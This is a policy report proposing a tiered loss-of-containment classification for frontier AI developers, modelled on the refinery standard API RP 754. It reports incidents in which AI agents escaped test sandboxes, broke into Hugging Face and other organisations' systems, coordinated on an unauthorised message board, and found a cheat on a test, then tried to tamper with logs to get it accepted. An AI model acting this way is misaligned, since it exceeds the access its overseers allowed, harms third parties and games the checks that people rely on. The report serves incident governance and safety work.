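# Defining a Tier 1 loss-of-containment event for frontier AI developers

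## What a Tier 1 event is and why AI developers might need one

A Tier 1 event is the most serious class of accident in the safety statistics of the oil refining and chemical industries. For example, a refinery records one when more than a set quantity of a toxic or flammable material escapes within an hour, or when a release kills someone. Every company that adopts the scheme applies the same written test. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no shared test like this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the field has not yet developed a standardised classification of incidents.

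In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, escaped from a closed test environment at the developer OpenAI onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to pass the test OpenAI had set them. The incident raises the questions of whether such an event belongs in the most serious class and who decides.

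Opinions differed on how serious the break-in was. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some safety experts quoted in a Fortune article about OpenAI's rogue models (2026) thought the models might have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a pause in development. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told the same site that an earlier bill of his, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack.

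*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious and its immediate consequences as limited. Both descriptions are right, and much of the disagreement comes from whether people judge the event by how badly the barrier failed or by how much damage followed.

### The four tiers

The industrial scheme grew out of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Afterward, an independent review panel and the US Chemical Safety Board both called for better safety indicators across the industry. The panel had noticed that a good record on ordinary workplace injuries did not indicate the risk of a major release. A site can have very few slips and falls and still be close to an explosion, so near-explosions needed a separate count.

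The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published the resulting standard, API RP 754, in April 2010. The current edition is *Recommended Practice 754* (2021). The standard uses a four-level pyramid built around the loss of primary containment, which API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines as an unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the equipment meant to hold it.

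| Tier | What it counts | Example at a refinery | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of greater consequence | A large leak of toxic gas | The public |
| 2 | Releases of lesser consequence | A smaller leak of the same gas | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Equipment runs past its safe operating limit and a shutdown system cuts in | The company and the site |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | The share of safety training and maintenance checks that staff complete on schedule | The company and the site |

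Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators because they record what has already gone wrong. Tiers 3 and 4 are mostly leading indicators because a site can act on them before anything escapes. The distinction is blurry. In testimony to the Chemical Safety Board, API (2012) quoted the sociologist Andrew Hopkins as saying that the label hardly matters as long as the indicator measures whether the controls work.

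The pyramid shape means there should be few events at the top and many at the bottom. *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), advises companies to check that their own counts fit this pattern. It also warns against taking lower-tier counts at face value. When a company starts a near-miss programme, reports tend to increase, which is a good sign because staff are noticing more. That alone would make Tier 3 a poor basis for ranking companies publicly. CCPS adds that Tier 3 indicators depend too much on the particular facility to support comparison between companies.

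The tiers are based on a model of safety as a series of imperfect barriers, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them. A Tier 3 event gets through some of the barriers. A Tier 1 event shows weakness in several, and CCPS holds that this is true even when a backup system, such as the wall around a storage tank, catches what escaped. A release that hurt nobody can therefore still be a Tier 1 event and reveal a lot about weaknesses in the barriers.

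OpenAI also had a series of lower-tier events before July, although it had no tiered system for classifying them. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent tried on 8 May to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, and failed. By analogy with the refinery, this was a Tier 3 event, a challenge to a barrier that held. By 26 May, other agents had reached the internet by the same route. Tier 3 reporting is meant to get observations of such activity to the people who need them. An internal team saw some of the activity at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

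### What a top tier is for

The plainest use of a Tier 1 definition is to make counts comparable. API told the Chemical Safety Board that an indicator can serve for comparison only if its definition is precise enough for everyone to apply it in the same way. CCPS puts the requirement as a test of people: different trained staff who look at the same event should reach the same result. Once they do, arithmetic becomes possible. The Tier 1 rate of a company is

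rate = (number of Tier 1 events × 200,000) ÷ total hours worked,

where 200,000 hours is roughly what 100 people work in a year. A company with two Tier 1 events in four million hours has a rate of 0.1, and anyone can set that beside the rate of a competitor ten times its size.

API's definition took work to settle even though it covers physical substances that can be weighed. Within about two years of publication, API had posted some twenty-five clarifications of how to classify particular events. It planned to release industry totals first, anonymous company figures a year later and named ones only after that. AI developers would start with less agreement on what to count. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some incident databases include events that could have caused harm, while others, and most policy definitions, require harm that has occurred. They also list as unsolved how to decide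 when one incident ends and another begins. In the Hugging Face case, for example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack itself. That could be one event, or 700, or one for each system the agents entered. Hours worked would also be a poor denominator for incident rates at a company where a single set of experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

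Classifying an event as top-tier also prompts an investigation. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017) explains that the 2016 edition of RP 754 requires a site to describe each Tier 1 or Tier 2 event in writing and assign causes from a fixed list. Companies then pool the findings to learn which units and equipment fail most often.

An outside inquiry into an AI incident currently depends on the developer's invitation. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, work at its offices for a total of six days. The inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates OpenAI chose, and excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praise the access they got,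 but say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting anyone in, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting. METR has since asked for independent root-cause investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. A Tier 1 definition would be a way to decide, before an incident happens, which incidents get such an investigation.

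This matters most for the third use of a definition, which is to stop a company from deciding after an accident whether it was serious. CCPS wants indicators to be independent of pressure to achieve a particular outcome, and that pressure is strong in the days after an accident. It need not involve bad faith. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the company's research network. Staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, found the message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop. They were judging something new. OpenAI is now writing severity-based triggers for such behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

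Developers have the same discretion over whether to disclose an incident. OpenAI published this one voluntarily, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, welcomed the disclosure but objected that "the law shouldn't give them a choice". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raised the question of how many developers have had similar escapes without disclosing them. Without a common duty to report, outsiders can't distinguish a company that has had no incidents from one that hasn't disclosed them.

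RP 754 leaves companies some discretion, because adoption is voluntary and they classify their own events, but they cannot change a threshold after an event. When the damage threshold for a Tier 1 fire was $25,000, a plant manager who had just had a $60,000 fire could not raise it to exclude that fire. The drafting committee later decided that the threshold was too low and raised it to $100,000 for all companies, by formal ballot and after two full years of data.

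A fixed reporting threshold can be set in the wrong place. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that the California and New York laws set the bar so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". California's emergency services office defends a high bar, saying SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Both concerns are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile in a law with a single threshold, because incidents below it go unreported. A pyramid eases the conflict because the top tier can stay narrow while lower tiers cover the other incidents. OpenAI now wants SB 53 toughened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

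Researchers have proposed AI severity scales to help officials decide how to respond to incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard" according to whether they need an international response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) has three severity classes, with responses ranging from closer monitoring of a misbehaving system to shutting down power infrastructure. Neither scale produces a count that could be used to compare developers or track one developer from year to year.

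### What an AI developer has to contain

A refinery contains chemicals. A frontier developer has several different things to keep in, and they fail in different ways.

The most valuable thing a developer has to contain is its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The developer puts safeguards around the weights: filters that block dangerous requests and answers, standing instructions to the model, and monitors that watch what it does. A model can run without these safeguards, and OpenAI switched some of them off for its cybersecurity evaluation to measure the models' capabilities. It later found that the instructions and software it normally wraps around ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in that evaluation more than a hundredfold.

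A model is deployed externally when customers can use it and internally when the company uses it itself, often before any public release and sometimes without planning one. The model that drove the break-in was an internal research prototype. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, Booth found no law that governed the security of internal deployments.

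An agent can run programs, browse the web and use passwords it finds, as well as answer questions. Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's sandbox allowed one connection, to the server for software packages, and the agents used it to get out.

The last term, uplift, is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what they could do without it. A model gives almost no uplift when it repeats a textbook account of how viruses spread, but it may give a great deal when it finds the mistake in someone's failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus.

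These parts give four candidates for an AI Tier 1 event. The first is that someone outside the company obtains a copy of the weights. The second is that a model goes into use, inside or outside the company, without the approval or tests that the developer's own rules require. The third is that a model's answer gets past the safeguards and gives a user substantial uplift towards something like a biological weapon. The fourth is that an agent enters, changes or damages other people's systems, as happened to Hugging Face.

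All four raise the same two questions. The first is whether harm must occur before an event is Tier 1. Under RP 754, a large enough chemical release counts even if the wind carries it away from everyone. Stolen weights might likewise hurt nobody for months, and the developer might never learn what the thief did with them. The second question is what to measure instead of kilograms released. A refinery can estimate how much gas escaped and look up the limit for that gas. At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories over about three days, but there is no table of limits for any of that.

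## How API RP 754 decides that a release is Tier 1

The table of limits is only part of the industrial test. A company first asks whether material escaped from a process in an unplanned or uncontrolled way. If so, it checks a short list of consequences, and any one of them makes the event Tier 1, even if no one consults the table.

The accident behind the standard shows why the list has several entries. On 23 March 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled during start-up, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). The tower's pressure-relief devices opened and sent heated flammable liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum could not hold all the liquid, and some of it reached the surrounding area and ignited. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

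In 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers union to jointly write a standard for safety indicators. CCPS supplied a definition of a potentially catastrophic release, which became the basis for Tier 1. The union left the drafting committee in August 2009 to protest the balance of votes between management and everyone else, and API published the first edition in April 2010. It published the second in 2016 and the third in 2021. In August 2026 API announced a fourth edition, which adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation and refines how companies assess releases (API, 2026). The announcement does not include the new thresholds, so the figures below come from the third edition.

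### Whether something escaped from a process

"Process" is a broad term here that covers reactors, tanks, pipes, boilers, cooling towers and wastewater plants, but an event counts only if the process played a direct part in the damage. CCPS gives the example of a worker who falls from a ladder in a process unit and misses a shift. This is an ordinary workplace injury unless a chemical release caused the fall, which would make it a process safety event. A fire in an office building does not count, even if the building is on refinery land.

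API also excludes some activities from the scheme, including routine emissions under a permit. Trucks and ships are excluded too, except while they are connected to the process or being connected. This boundary is so exact that, for a truck, it can be the moment when someone sets the wheel chocks.

The standard also excludes research and development laboratories, but it covers pilot plants. A pilot plant is a trial installation that makes the equivalent of a saleable product, whether or not anyone sells it, so that engineers can tune the chemistry and design the full-size plant. The standard therefore excludes experiments but covers production equipment, even when that equipment is still on trial. An AI version would need a similar distinction, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

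The company that operates a facility counts the events there, and the parties agree in advance which company that is. On a site with several companies, the one that runs the unit where an event began counts it.

A spill counts even if secondary containment, such as the wall around a storage tank, catches all of it. API measures a release from its beginning until it ends, not until somebody brings the spill under control. If a fire inside a vessel bursts it, the company checks for Tier 1 consequences just as it would if the leak had come first.

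### The list of triggers

Once a company has established that a release occurred, it checks the triggers. Most are consequence triggers, which make an event Tier 1 because of the harm or disruption that followed. The quantity threshold is a breach trigger, which makes an event Tier 1 because a barrier failed, whether or not harm followed. API calls both kinds "consequences".

| Trigger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
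|---|---|---|
| Harm to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that makes the person unfit for work on a later day | A lesser injury that still needs more than first aid |
| Harm to a third party, such as a visitor or neighbour | Death or hospital admission | None |
| Disruption to the community | An officially declared evacuation or order to shelter indoors, even as a precaution | None |
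| Fire or explosion | $100,000 or more in direct cost | $2,500 or more in direct cost |
| Amount released within any one hour | At or above the Tier 1 threshold | At or above the Tier 2 threshold |
| Discharge through a pressure-relief device, or an emission beyond permit limits | At or above the Tier 1 threshold, with one of four further effects | At or above the Tier 2 threshold, with one of the same four effects |

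These entries have strict definitions that sometimes lead to odd results. Hospital admission means formal acceptance as an inpatient, so a night in the emergency room does not count by itself. A neighbour who breathes gas and goes home after emergency room treatment therefore triggers neither tier, but a contractor with the same symptoms triggers Tier 1 if they are unfit for work the next day, even if that day is a Sunday.

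An evacuation makes a release Tier 1 only if a recognised official, such as a fire or police chief, or someone with delegated authority orders it. It does not count if residents leave on their own initiative. A precautionary order counts even if the gas never came near anyone, so the company cannot avoid the classification by arguing afterwards that the order was unnecessary.

Direct cost covers repairs, clean-up and waste disposal, but not lost production, lost profit, fines or emergency response. A fire that needs $80,000 of repairs and stops a unit for a month is therefore Tier 2 on cost, even if lost sales run to millions. The narrow definition is practical because a repair bill is easier to establish than a loss of business.

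### How the thresholds follow the hazard

The quantity threshold depends on what escaped. API sorts materials into eight classes by how toxic, flammable or corrosive they are, and more dangerous classes have lower thresholds.

| Material | Tier 1, outdoors | Tier 1, indoors | Tier 2, outdoors | Tier 2, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal if inhaled, most toxic class | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
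| Fatal if inhaled, next class | 25 kg | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | 1.25 kg |
| Toxic if inhaled | 100 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg | 5 kg |
| Harmful if inhaled | 200 kg | 20 kg | 20 kg | 10 kg |
| Flammable gases and extremely flammable liquids | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| Highly flammable liquids and lighter crude oil | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |
| Less flammable liquids, heavy crude oil, and gases such as nitrogen that can suffocate | 2,000 kg | 200 kg | 200 kg | 100 kg |
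| Strong acids and alkalis, and combustible liquids that escape below their flash point | No threshold | No threshold | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |

The Tier 1 threshold for heavy crude oil is thus 400 times the threshold for the most toxic material. The outdoor Tier 2 threshold is a tenth of the outdoor Tier 1 threshold, and so is the indoor Tier 1 threshold. The indoor Tier 1 threshold used to be half the outdoor one, but according to Chemical Processing the drafting committee lowered it in 2016 after computer models of spreading gas showed that much smaller indoor releases could have consequences like those outdoors, even in a well-ventilated building. A building counts as indoors if it has four walls, a floor and a roof, even with its doors open.

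The one-hour limit focuses the measure on sudden releases. If 40 kg of a gas with a 25 kg threshold escapes outdoors within an hour, the event is Tier 1. If the same amount leaks evenly over four hours, only 10 kg escapes in any one hour, and the event is Tier 2. When nobody can establish how long a release lasted, as can happen with an overnight leak, CCPS tells companies to assume one hour, which is the stricter treatment.

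This system needs a hazard classification that distinguishes degrees of danger, which the committee did not always have. For the 2016 edition, it considered using every hazard class in the Globally Harmonized System, the United Nations scheme for labelling chemicals, including those for carcinogens and substances that harm aquatic life. The scheme grades toxic gases by strength but not carcinogens, so ethanol would have had the same threshold as 1-azoxypropane, which some studies found to be a hundred million times more potent. The committee rejected the idea and covered only acute dangers. A release that mainly raises the risk of cancer over decades can therefore stay below Tier 1, even if it is severe.

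The committee also reclassifies materials as experience builds up. Strong acids and alkalis had a Tier 1 threshold until 2021, when the committee removed it because, according to CCPS, releases of corrosives tended to do less damage than releases of toxic or flammable materials.

Steam, hot water and compressed air have no threshold quantity, so a release of them can be Tier 1 only through its consequences. A ruptured steam line can discharge for hours without the amount released making it Tier 1. But if the steam burns a worker badly enough to keep them off work the next day, or kills a visitor, the event is Tier 1. API includes these materials because they can cause such harm even when the quantity released is a poor measure of the danger, so the scheme was never based on mass alone.

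### The special rule for relief devices

A pressure-relief device is a valve or disc that opens when pressure gets too high, so that the vessel does not burst. API classes the resulting unplanned release of material as a loss of primary containment, even though the device worked as intended. Counting every large discharge as Tier 1 would put a working safeguard in the same class as an equipment failure such as a cracked pipe.

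The compromise is to require two things. The discharge must reach the threshold quantity within an hour, and at least one of four effects must follow:

- liquid falls to the ground along with the vapour, which engineers call rainout;
- the material reaches a potentially unsafe location;
- people on the site have to evacuate or shelter, other than as a precaution;
- the authorities protect the public, for example by closing a road, even as a precaution.

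Many relief devices send material to a flare, which burns it, or to a scrubber, which cleans it, rather than straight into the air. The company then measures the quantity where it leaves the relief device and looks for the four effects where it reaches the atmosphere. If 600 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors from a cracked pipe and does not ignite, the event is Tier 1, but the same release through a relief valve to a flare that burns it safely is neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, as long as none of the other triggers applies. It can still count at Tier 3 as a demand on a safety system.

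A discharge counts as reaching an unsafe location if it creates a potential hazard at ground level or on a raised work platform, even if nobody is there (the standard's wording is "whether present or not"). A site can avoid this only by controlling access in advance, with authorised entry or with barriers and warning signs. The same two-part test applies to an upset emission, which is a discharge from a permitted source, such as a furnace stack, beyond what its permit allows.

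### Severity points and the event rate

A Tier 1 event has a minimum size but no maximum, so the Texas City explosion and a 5 kg leak of a very toxic gas that blew away harmlessly would each count as one event. The 2016 edition added an optional system of severity points to distinguish such cases, and the 2021 edition made it compulsory. A company scores each event in five categories and adds up the points.

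| Points | People | Direct cost of fire or explosion | Amount released in an hour | Community | Environment off the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A worker needs more than first aid | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 times the threshold | Shelter order, road closure or evacuation under 3 hours | Clean-up costs $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | A worker misses work, or a third party needs more than first aid | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 times | Shelter order or road closure over 3 hours, or evacuation of 3 to 24 hours | $1 million to $10 million, or small-scale harm to wildlife |
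| 9 | One worker dies, or a hospital admits one third party | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 times | Evacuation of 24 to 48 hours | $10 million to $100 million, or medium-scale harm to wildlife |
| 27 | Several workers die, a hospital admits several third parties, or a third party dies | $100 million or more | 27 times or more | Evacuation over 48 hours | $100 million or more, or large-scale harm to wildlife |

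Suppose 80 kg of a toxic gas with a threshold of 25 kg escapes outdoors within an hour and does not ignite. That is 3.2 times the threshold, which gives 3 points. Officials evacuate the neighbourhood for five hours, for another 3 points. A hospital admits one resident, for 9 points. The total is

3 + 3 + 9 = 15 points.

The gas release, the evacuation and the hospital admission would each have made this event Tier 1, but the company records only one event. The lowest score is usually 1, and the highest is 135, which is 27 points in each of the five categories.

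When a company scores the amount released, it counts only what got past secondary containment, so a wall that holds most of a spill lowers the score without changing the tier. Fires and explosions get no points for the amount released, because their effects are scored in the other columns.

API warns against reading a higher score as a "worse" event. For example, a release of 675 kg of the same gas over empty fields would score 27 points, because it is 27 times the threshold, while a burst steam line that killed one worker and did nothing else would score 9. Hardly anyone would call the gas release worse. API also says it does not mean to equate the categories, so giving 9 points to both a death and a long evacuation does not imply that the two matter equally. This makes the total hard to interpret, since adding points from different columns only makes sense if they are in some way comparable.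 The scores are more useful for identifying events that were serious in several ways at once.

Companies can divide either the number of events or the number of points by hours worked. Take the company from the previous section, with two Tier 1 events in four million hours and a rate of 0.1. If one event scored 15 points and the other scored 1, its severity rate would be

16 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 0.8.

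The hours include those worked by contractors. The CSB estimates that contractors may make up half the workforce, and they often do the work during start-ups and shutdowns, when the risk is high. The hours exclude major construction projects, because counting thousands of temporary builders would lower the rate without making the plant safer.

Hours worked is an imperfect measure of exposure to danger, because a highly automated plant has few workers but may hold as much flammable material as a crowded one. API considered alternatives, such as the amount of material a plant processes, but says it chose hours because companies already have the figures and because hours apply to many kinds of operation. When the committee reconsidered the choice for the 2016 edition, it found that the other measures gave substantially the same results.

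### What critics say about Tier 1 counts

The most serious criticism is that a single site has too few Tier 1 events to reliably measure changes in their rate. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, which evaluated the first edition in 2012, found that API had not addressed the statistical validity of its indicators. At a public hearing that July, the board's director of recommendations presented figures from a statistician the board had hired. *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) reported that a refinery with 2,000 workers could expect one or two Tier 1 events a year. With numbers that small, many sites could reliably detect a change only if their rate at least doubled. A refinery with 2,000 workers is also large, since roughly 80% of US refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees.

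Suppose events at a refinery happen at random, at an average of 1.5 a year. The chance of a year with none is e^(−1.5), or about 22%, and the chance of a year with three or more is about 19%. The refinery could go from three events to none, and its managers could collect a bonus for the improvement, even though nothing about the plant had changed.

Nibarger (2012), speaking for the Steelworkers at the same hearing, doubted that the counts would be valid even for whole companies or the whole industry. He said their limited usefulness "was by design".

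API saw a different purpose for the counts, and told the hearing that learning at a particular site should come mainly from Tiers 3 and 4. Gomez accepted that Tiers 1 and 2 were potentially useful for judging the industry as a whole. For 2011, 32 companies with 92% of US refining capacity had reported their events to the refiners' trade association.

The critics are right on the narrow statistical point, and the later editions have not solved the problem. Severity points make a single site's figures vary even more, because one event worth 40 points can outweigh years of small ones. Pooling data across sites helps, but it needs many sites, and there are only a few frontier AI developers. A single Tier 1 event can still prompt an investigation, which does not depend on statistics.

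Critics also objected to what the standard leaves out. Gomez listed releases where the controls "functioned as designed", routine emissions allowed by law, and leak fires that workers controlled with steam jets. The CSB thought that many such events could reasonably be considered warnings of something worse. Nibarger complained that the committee's majority had treated releases to flares and similar systems as non-events. API sees a discharge that burns safely in a flare as evidence that a barrier worked, while the critics see it as evidence that the process got out of control and that the site was relying on one of its last barriers. Both are right, and the standard handles this by leaving such events to Tier 3.

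That answer is weak because Tier 3 indicators are neither public nor comparable. The CSB objected that outsiders therefore could not compare the indicators most likely to give early warning. It also wanted firmer protection for employees who report near misses, because an indicator that depends on their reports is unreliable if they are unwilling to come forward.

The makeup of the committee that wrote the definition was also disputed. The CSB had asked for it to include labour, government, environmental groups and scientists, but found that industry dominated it and that it had no regulators, community leaders or statisticians. API's documents show that the union participated actively before it left, and the CSB records that it took part in 10 of the 11 meetings and conference calls over about two years. API had also invited a broad range of people, but membership was voluntary and many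 of those the CSB had hoped for did not join.

The board voted two to one in 2012 to call API's response acceptable but unfinished. Ten years later, it closed the matter as an "acceptable alternative action". It welcomed the compulsory severity points but noted that the committee still lacked the diversity the board had asked for. The CSB's summary of the decision does not discuss statistical validity.

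Changes to the definition also make Tier 1 counts hard to compare over time. In 2016, a higher cost threshold moved smaller fires from Tier 1 to Tier 2. In 2021, the committee downgraded corrosives, so acid spills no longer counted as Tier 1 unless they met another trigger. CCPS acknowledges that this may lower the number of reported events without lowering the amount of acid released. Each change had a sensible reason, and a fixed dollar threshold would also distort the counts, because inflation slowly pushes smaller fires over it. But a company whose Tier 1 count fell between 2015 and 2022 can't tell how much safer it became until it reclassifies its old events under the new rules.

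## What containment means for an AI developer

Applying API's definition of a loss of primary containment to AI requires deciding what counts as the material, what counts as the equipment that holds it, and which releases are unplanned or uncontrolled. No standards body has done this for AI developers, so the rules suggested here are illustrations.

### What could escape, and what holds it in

API defines a material as a substance that can cause harm because of its chemical or physical properties. At a frontier developer, the nearest equivalents are a model's weights, access to the model, its dangerous outputs and its actions. Each can escape without the others. For example, someone who borrows a password can use a model without holding a copy of its weights, and a user with a legitimate account can get a dangerous output.

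The weights are the most like a chemical because they are a definite thing in a definite place. But a definition that covered only weights would leave out the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents' commands, not weights, reached the victim, and one that covered only actions would leave out a theft. An AI standard would therefore need to cover all four, each with its own barriers.

| What could escape | Primary barrier | Possible secondary containment |
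|---|---|---|
| Weights | Restricted storage, encryption, limits on who can copy the files | Almost none once a copy is outside |
| Access to the model | Accounts, passwords, lists of approved users | Closing accounts and ending sessions |
| Dangerous outputs | Training to refuse, filters that check an answer before the user sees it | Later review of conversations, account bans |
| Agent actions | Sandbox, permissions, network rules | Alarms that pause the agent, outer network limits, restoring altered systems (rollback) |

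These barriers are not interchangeable. Siddik (2026) points out in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that an output filter blocks individual answers but does not contain an agent that already has somewhere to run its code.

In a refinery, secondary containment is an impermeable physical barrier designed to limit the effect of material that has already escaped. Hardly anything in the right-hand column is impermeable, and an alarm helps only if someone acts on it, but primary and secondary barriers still differ in function. A barrier is primary if material must pass it to escape, and secondary if it acts after the escape. A filter that stops an answer before the user reads it is primary, while the same filter run on yesterday's conversations is secondary.

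Nested barriers are harder to classify. API treats a closed double-walled tank as primary containment, but it treats the outer wall of an open-top one as secondary. By the same logic, an agent that breaks out of one sandbox into a second, sealed one has not left primary containment. OpenAI's arrangement in July was more like the open-top tank, because the server next to the sandbox had its own internet connection. Refineries also count leaks that stay inside the fence. Agents that reach the developer's general research network have therefore left primary containment, even if they never reach an outside system.

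Secondary containment, such as a wall around a tank, also has to exist before the event. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, and began cutting the research systems' outside connections. These steps were emergency response rather than secondary containment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses "containment" for this kind of response, including shutting down networks and data centres. It also proposes automatic circuit-breakers that a developer or government would install in advance, which would fit the industrial meaning of secondary containment better.

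A victim's defences should not count as the developer's secondary containment. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and that OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

### Evaluations and internal use

RP 754 excludes research laboratories but covers pilot plants. An evaluation has the same purpose as a laboratory experiment, since it measures what a model can do. But API describes a laboratory as a place with controlled conditions, and some recent evaluations lacked them.

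After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left access open. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither company noticed until July.

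Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a low rate that still matters because a developer carries out so many runs. An exemption for any test that the developer believed was sealed would have covered all six. A better rule would exempt an evaluation only if someone has checked that no path leads from it to real systems, and would treat every other evaluation as a pilot plant. API is similarly strict about new construction, which is exempt only while a physical barrier or gap isolates it from the process and before any process fluid enters. A sandbox containing a capable model is comparable to new construction that process fluid has already entered.

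Siddik suggests that, for this check, the developer could list the tools, passwords and network paths available to the agent, test those paths before the run, and decide who can pause it. Anthropic likewise concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

Internal deployment resembles a pilot plant even more closely. Engineers build pilot plants because some problems appear only when equipment runs as it would in production. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of its Mythos model's behaviour before letting agents based on the model work more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network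 are hard to test in a day. A definition that began at public release would exclude events during internal use.

"Outside" also needs a definition for a model that never leaves the company. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask developers how often an internal model has acted beyond its "authorized boundary". Their examples include escaping a sandbox, obtaining passwords nobody issued to it, disabling monitoring and changing its own permissions. Many of these acts would belong in Tier 3, but the list makes the boundary concrete enough for two people to agree whether an agent crossed it.

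Counting events that occur during evaluations might lead developers to test less, since those that test most have the most chances to record an event. Excluding these events would probably be worse, because developers often switch off safeguards for evaluations, leaving containment to depend mostly on the sandbox.

### Whether the escapes were ordinary security failures

Some security specialists think the recent escapes had familiar causes. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as containment problems and argues that the controls that stop a human intruder also stop an agent. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US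 cybersecurity agency, told Johnson (2026) for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that companies can monitor agents and restrict their permissions if they accept some loss of speed and capability.

This view fits Anthropic's incidents well. Claude left through an open connection and got into real systems using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model) than to a failure of model alignment.

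The view fits OpenAI's incident less well. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and shared them with one another. Greenblatt, one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". Still, some of the weaknesses were ordinary. On 19 July the agents took over a machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system, and OpenAI says old fundamentals such as separated networks and strong authentication remain vital.

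A containment definition does not have to settle this dispute, because an event is classified before its cause is investigated. A pipe that bursts has lost containment whether the cause was untreated rust or something unknown to science. If Thallam and McKerchar are right, the case for counting these events is stronger, because an auditor could check the barriers against existing standards and a developer could hardly call the escape unforeseeable.

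The model's behaviour still matters. McKerchar warns that giving an agent permission to attack one target does not limit where it goes, and he sees value in training and instructions as extra layers of defence. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although it had broken in by then.

### Planned releases

API's definition covers releases that are unplanned *or* uncontrolled. Read literally, "uncontrolled" would include every open-weight release, because a developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot control the copies afterwards. The sensible translation is to apply "uncontrolled" to the act of release. A refinery's sale of petrol is likewise not considered a leak, even though the refinery cannot control the petrol after selling it.

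AI developers could adapt the industrial rule that permitted emissions can count as events only when they exceed the permit. The equivalent of the permit would be a release plan, approved in advance, that states which version of the model will be released, to whom, when and with which safeguards. Only a release outside the plan would be unplanned and could therefore count as an event.

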